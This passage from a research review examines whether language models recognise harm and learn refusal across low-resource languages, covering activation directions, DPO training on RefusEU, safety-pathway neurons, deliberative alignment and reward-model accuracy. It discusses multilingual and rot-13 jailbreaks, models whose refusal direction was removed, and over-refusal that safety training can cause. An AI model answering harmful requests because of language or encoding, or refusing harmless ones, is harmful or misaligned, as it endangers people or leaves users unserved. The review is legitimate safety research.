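Ifebi and colleagues measured both separation and angle on matched pairs. In all but their lowest tier of languages, a classifier trained on each language separated harmful from harmless requests well, ranking a random pair correctly at least 85% of the time. But the angle between each language's harmfulness directions and the English ones was large in every language, ranging from 40° to 65° for well-resourced languages such as French and German and from 85° to 90° for the lowest tier.

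These angles probably exaggerate the differences between languages. The directions came from the weights of classifiers trained on 770 requests per language, in a space with thousands of dimensions. With so few examples, many directions separate the two groups equally well, so even two classifiers for the same language could be far from parallel. The increase in angle from well-resourced to poorly resourced languages is more informative than the size of the angles.

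### Does a high score mean that a model recognises harm?

In high-resource languages, the models refused nearly 90% of harmful requests and almost no harmless ones. The difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests therefore mixes recognition of harm with preparation for a refusal. Aziz and colleagues call this difference a harmfulness direction and Wang and colleagues call it a refusal direction, although they computed it in much the same way from largely the same requests. A low score in Amharic could mean that the model only weakly recognises the harm, or that it recognises the harm but only weakly prepares to refuse.

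Kompella and Mahajan computed a harmfulness direction from the requests and a second direction from the difference between responses that refused and responses that complied. The two directions were almost perpendicular at every layer, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.1. When they strengthened the harmfulness direction as Sarvam-30B wrote its response, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A change of the same size in a random direction made the model refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

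This is the most direct evidence that a model can encode harm without acting on it. The sample was small, so the 65% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Sarvam-30B reasons before it answers, mostly in English even when the request is in an Indian language, so other models may work differently.

Topic could also explain the results of Aziz and colleagues. Their harmless requests are general tasks from a dataset for training assistants, so they differ from the harmful requests in topic as well as harm. A direction that detects crime and weapons would separate the two groups even if the model couldn't tell a request for a bomb recipe from a question about bomb disposal.

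Matched pairs make that less likely, and they give worse results for the rarest languages. Ifebi and colleagues tested three models, and in the late layers of all three, classifiers for Yoruba and Zulu did little better than chance. Aziz and colleagues found good separation in Yoruba with two of the same models, but they used unmatched requests and earlier layers. The models may therefore fail to recognise harm in Yoruba, and if so, recalibrating a threshold would not help, because the information is missing.

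Even matched pairs aren't a complete test of understanding. In one of Ifebi and colleagues' pairs, the harmful request asks for a letter inciting violence and the harmless one asks for a letter encouraging peace. A model that knows the word for "violence" could tell them apart without following the rest of the sentence. A harder test would use the same alarming words in both requests and change only what the user wants to do.

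Harm seems to remain readable inside models in many low-resource languages, even where refusal fails. But results conflict on whether this holds for the rarest languages, and on how closely the directions found in low-resource languages match the English ones. Testing all the proposed directions at every layer, on one set of matched requests written by native speakers, would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences in method.

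All of these experiments used open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. Audits found little or no loss of refusal in several frontier models, but outside researchers can't read those models' activations to see whether they encode harm differently. Recalibration also doesn't show whether retraining a model to refuse in one language would raise the low scores in others.

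## Training experiments: does refusal learned in one language carry over?

When a model answers harmful requests in Latvian, an auditor usually can't tell whether its developer left Latvian out of the safety data or included it to little effect. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by training two copies of the same model that differ only in the languages of their safety examples. Any consistent difference in how the copies refuse must come from those examples. The experimenter can also test a language absent from the added safety data, which is the case that mismatched generalisation is about.

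Most of these experiments use preference training. Each example has a request, a preferred response (here a refusal) and a rejected one (a harmful answer). Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, learns from these examples directly, without a separate reward model to score responses. For a request *x* with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, it minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]).

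π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory, and β sets how strongly training keeps π close to π₀. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer.

### English training and toxic text in 17 languages

In 2024, the published evidence suggested that refusal carried over poorly between languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, cite four papers as evidence of this, but report that training models in English to avoid toxic text did carry over to other languages. They trained six models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models opening lines meant to provoke toxic text in 17 languages, and the models wrote 25 continuations of each. The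 table gives the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation.

| Model | Before | After English-only training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

Li and colleagues traced the transfer to units inside the network that respond to toxic prompts and promote toxic words across many languages. English training reduced these units' activity, so it worked in the other languages too. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted under 2% of those models' parameters.

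Transfer was strongest in languages where a model's activations could be used to reliably match English sentences with their translations. mGPT's toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, which the model represents less like English.

None of the 17 languages has very little text online. Writing less toxic text is also easier than refusing requests selectively, because a model can do it by avoiding certain words, while selective refusal requires working out what the user wants.

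### RefusEU: refusal in 12 European languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on refusal. The preprint and the Findings of the ACL version have the same title and abstract, so they are the same study.

The dataset, RefusEU, pairs harmful requests in 12 languages with a refusal and a harmful answer. Krasnodębska and colleagues started from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose refusals other developers had disabled by removing the refusal direction. They trained the models with DPO on different mixtures of languages and tested each resulting model on 1,400 new harmful requests per language.

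They class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. They use "low-resource" loosely, since Aziz and colleagues put Polish in their top tier. The table gives average unsafe response rates.

| Safety data | Examples | 8B: high | 8B: low | 70B: high | 70B: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
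| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues' results are strong evidence that refusal learned in English transfers to other languages. Training on fewer than 3,000 English examples eliminated 94% of the smaller model's unsafe responses in the low-resource languages and 87% of the larger model's. The researchers conclude that English-only training isn't enough for safety in other languages. That is fair for the larger model, which still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak.

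They also write that training on all 12 languages gave the lowest rates for both models. That is true for the 70B model, but for the 8B model this mixture gave the highest average of the four, 3.5%, compared with 2.5% for English alone.

Even for the 70B model, it's unclear whether the variety of languages made the difference, because the full mixture has 12 times as many examples as the English one. The starting models also had a refusal direction removed, which doesn't undo everything they learned from the developer's safety training, and that training may have included other languages. The English examples may therefore have restored a mechanism that already worked across languages rather than built a new one.

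### One training language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately, with the same number of examples in each run. The next table shows five of the 12 runs. The last column gives the average unsafe response rate over the 11 languages that the model wasn't trained on in that run.

| Training language | Tested in English | Tested in Polish | Tested in Latvian | Average of the other 11 |
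|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| French | 1.1% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| Polish | 12.0% | 3.4% | 19.6% | 8.6% |
| Lithuanian | 26.6% | 20.3% | 13.8% | 16.0% |
| Latvian | 35.0% | 33.0% | 8.1% | 22.0% |

Refusal carried over much better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. English examples even made the model safer in Latvian than Latvian examples did, and the same was true of Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian.

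One possible reason is that the model represents English requests more clearly, so English examples have a stronger effect on whatever the languages share. Another is that the Latvian examples were worse, because language models wrote all of the requests and responses and may write clumsy Latvian. In a manual check of 1,200 examples, every preferred response was a valid refusal, which rules out wrong labels but not awkward text.

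Krasnodębska and colleagues also report better transfer between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. But the choice of training language seems to matter more than relatedness. Training on French examples cut the Czech rate to 1.9%, while training on Polish ones cut it only to 5.6%.

### What the training cost

Training barely reduced the models' general knowledge. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test, neither model's average score across 11 languages fell by more than 0.3 points with any training mixture.

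After English-only training, the share of the smaller model's answers that were in the user's language dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A Slovak speaker might therefore get a refusal in English, which is safe but not much use to someone who can't read it. The 70B model almost always replied in the user's language.

Every training example taught the models to refuse, and the safety tests contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly on them. The models could still pick the right answers to exam questions on the knowledge test, but that test did not measure whether they would answer a harmless question about kitchen knives in Slovak.

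### Shared safety pathways

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that carry refusal from one language to another. They identified neurons that contribute to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then linked pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tend to be active together or if changing the earlier one changes the later one, and called the result a safety pathway.

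The English pathway partly overlaps with those of other languages. To test whether the overlap matters, Miao and colleagues replaced its activity with the average for harmless requests. On AdvBench-x, a multilingual set of harmful requests, the unsafe response rate outside English rose from 31% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3 8B. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons changed almost nothing.

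They then trained only the neurons in the English pathway, under 1% of each model's parameters, on harmful requests with refusals in English and in translation. On AdvBench-x, Llama's unsafe response rate fell from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali and from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili.

To test unseen languages, they left one language out of the training data at a time and measured the unsafe response rate in it. They did this only with Gemma 2 9B. These are the results on MultiJail requests:

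| Language left out | Before training | After training on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Korean | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| Afrikaans | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Hungarian | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| Nepali | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Results improved in all five languages, but MultiJail has only 315 requests, so the change in Afrikaans is about five answers. The starting rates are also uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper puts untrained Gemma at 20.3% in Bengali on the same test.

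It's less clear that the choice of neurons caused the improvement. The next table shows average unsafe response rates on MultiJail for several ways of training on the safety data.

| What the researchers trained | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9% | 31.9% | 28.1% |
| Random neurons, same number | 9.6% | 9.0% | 26.9% |
| All parameters | 8.7% | 8.9% | 24.5% |
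| A small set of added weights | 2.5% | 5.9% | 24.9% |
| The safety pathway | 2.5% | 5.0% | 8.3% |

In Llama, training random neurons gave most of the benefit, so most of the improvement must have come from the safety data. In Gemma, an ordinary method that trains a small set of added weights did just as well as training the pathway. Training the pathway was far ahead only in Qwen, and the methods didn't all use the same learning rate or number of passes through the data.

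The benefit of adding translated examples also depended on the model. Training on English examples alone cut Gemma's rate of unsafe responses from 12.3% to 3.9%, which was 84% of the improvement from the full multilingual set. Qwen's rate was 23.4% after English-only training and 8.3% after multilingual training. The paper gives conflicting figures for untrained Qwen, so it's unclear whether the English examples helped it on this test.

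The models lost little general ability. Llama's score on a multilingual maths test went from 40.7% to 40.9%, and its score on a knowledge test from 51.9% to 51.4%. Qwen improved slightly on both. On XSTest, Gemma and Llama refused a smaller share of safe prompts than before, but Qwen's share rose from 1.6% to 5.6%. Qwen was also the only model in which pathway training had clearly beaten the other methods on MultiJail. Miao and colleagues report only one XSTest rate per model, so a larger rise in Bengali or Swahili could have gone unnoticed.

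### Teaching a model the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes another way to handle unfamiliar inputs, by teaching a model the text of its safety rules and training it to reason about them before it answers. To make the training data, OpenAI put the relevant rules in the prompt, had a model reason before responding, and then removed the rules from the prompt so that the model trained on this data had to learn them. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that was given the rules.

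In OpenAI's example, the model o1 receives a harmful request in rot-13, decodes it in its reasoning, compares it with the rules and refuses. The decoded request is in plain English, so refusal does not have to carry over to the cipher. The models in Bin Safi's experiments benefited similarly from first rewriting a request in its usual script. OpenAI reported strong generalisation to situations outside the training data, but its announcement gives no separate result for languages or encodings missing from the safety data.

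Later attempts to extend this approach to more languages have been small. BlueDot's course project *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a method that needs only about 1,000 examples. The result depended on translating the reasoning as well as the users' requests. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that training three small open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini made them less safe.

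Training can also carry over to unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't always. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training on chats in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas improved its own conduct in dilemmas where it had to act through software tools. Training on scenarios close to the test improved the test score but not behaviour in separate audits. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI made little difference in realistic tests.

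### Do reward models guess in low-resource languages?

In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training after pretraining can't work well in low-resource languages. Their main evidence is that reward models in these languages pick the better of two responses only 49% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. Reinforcement learning with such a reward model would give the language model no useful signal.

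The figure comes from *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which measured it in a single set of experiments built around Llama 2 7B. Lucas and colleagues also cite *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), but that paper doesn't show the figure.

| Study | Reward models | Languages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | One, in two versions | Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian, Urdu | 49.4% and 49.9% |
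| Shen and colleagues | The same | English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, French | 63.3% and 65.9% |
| Gureja and colleagues | The ten best they tested | 23, including Hindi, Persian and Ukrainian | 68.1% to 83.5% on average |

Gureja and colleagues tested ten models, and the lowest score in any language was 57.5%, in Persian. Their benchmark includes none of the five languages in which Shen and colleagues found accuracy at chance, so it does not test that result.

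Lucas and colleagues add that accuracy stays at chance at every model size, although Shen and colleagues' experiment can't show that. Lucas and colleagues do acknowledge that the figure comes mainly from Shen and colleagues and needs replication in more languages.

Poor translation may also have contributed. Shen and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model to produce the low-resource data. If it garbled both responses in Kamba, even a fluent speaker might have had to guess which was better. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but it learns from the same pairs, so poor translations would affect it too.

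### When a little data is enough

Shen and colleagues' training results are better evidence that weak pretraining can limit safety training. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on safe responses to harmful requests, with the data balanced across the ten languages. Their "harmful rate" leaves out irrelevant responses, so it isn't an unsafe response rate. Multiplying it by the share of relevant responses gives an approximate breakdown of all responses:

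| Languages | Stage | Harmful | Refused | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | Before training | 26% | 7% | 67% |
| High-resource | After training | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| Low-resource | Before training | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Low-resource | After training | 20% | 8% | 72% |

Refusals more than doubled in the high-resource languages but rose by only about three points in the low-resource ones, where harmful responses didn't fall at all. The model gave irrelevant responses to seven in ten requests in the low-resource languages, so it probably didn't understand most of them, and more examples of refusal won't teach it those languages. But it also gave irrelevant responses to most requests in the high-resource languages, so it was poor at following instructions in general.

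Shen and colleagues blame the gap between high- and low-resource languages on a lack of low-resource text in pretraining. To test this, they repeated the training on a version of Llama 2 pretrained on additional multilingual text. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both groups of languages, so the extra text seems to have helped a little, but it didn't narrow the gap.

Refusal can carry over to a language the model knows much less well than English. On Global MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, RefusEU's 8B model scored 64% in English and 41% in Lithuanian. English-only training still cut its unsafe response rate in Lithuanian from 41.9% to 3.4%. In cases like this, most of what refusal requires is already in the model, which is also why recalibration with 64 examples could restore many refusals without retraining.

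A developer can check which case applies by first sending the model harmless requests in the language. If it answers them sensibly but also answers harmful ones, a few thousand safety examples may be enough, even if they are all in English. Where failures remain, examples in the language itself can help. RefusEU's 70B model gave unsafe responses in Slovenian 19.8% of the time after training on English data, and 1.5% of the time after training on data in all 12 languages. Those examples should include harmless requests, or the model may learn to refuse requests just because they are in that language. If the model's answers to harmless requests are mostly irrelevant, it needs training on more text in the language before safety examples can help much.

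Safety training probably works in more low-resource languages now than it did in 2024. It did little for Llama 2 in Hausa, Igbo and Kamba, but worked well for Llama 3.1 in Bengali and Swahili. Because both the models and the languages differ, measuring how much better pretraining helped would require repeating the training on a newer model in Hausa, Igbo and Kamba. For encoded text, Tülu 3's harm gap on look-alike characters grew over its later training stages, but nobody varied the amount of encoded safety data to find out why.
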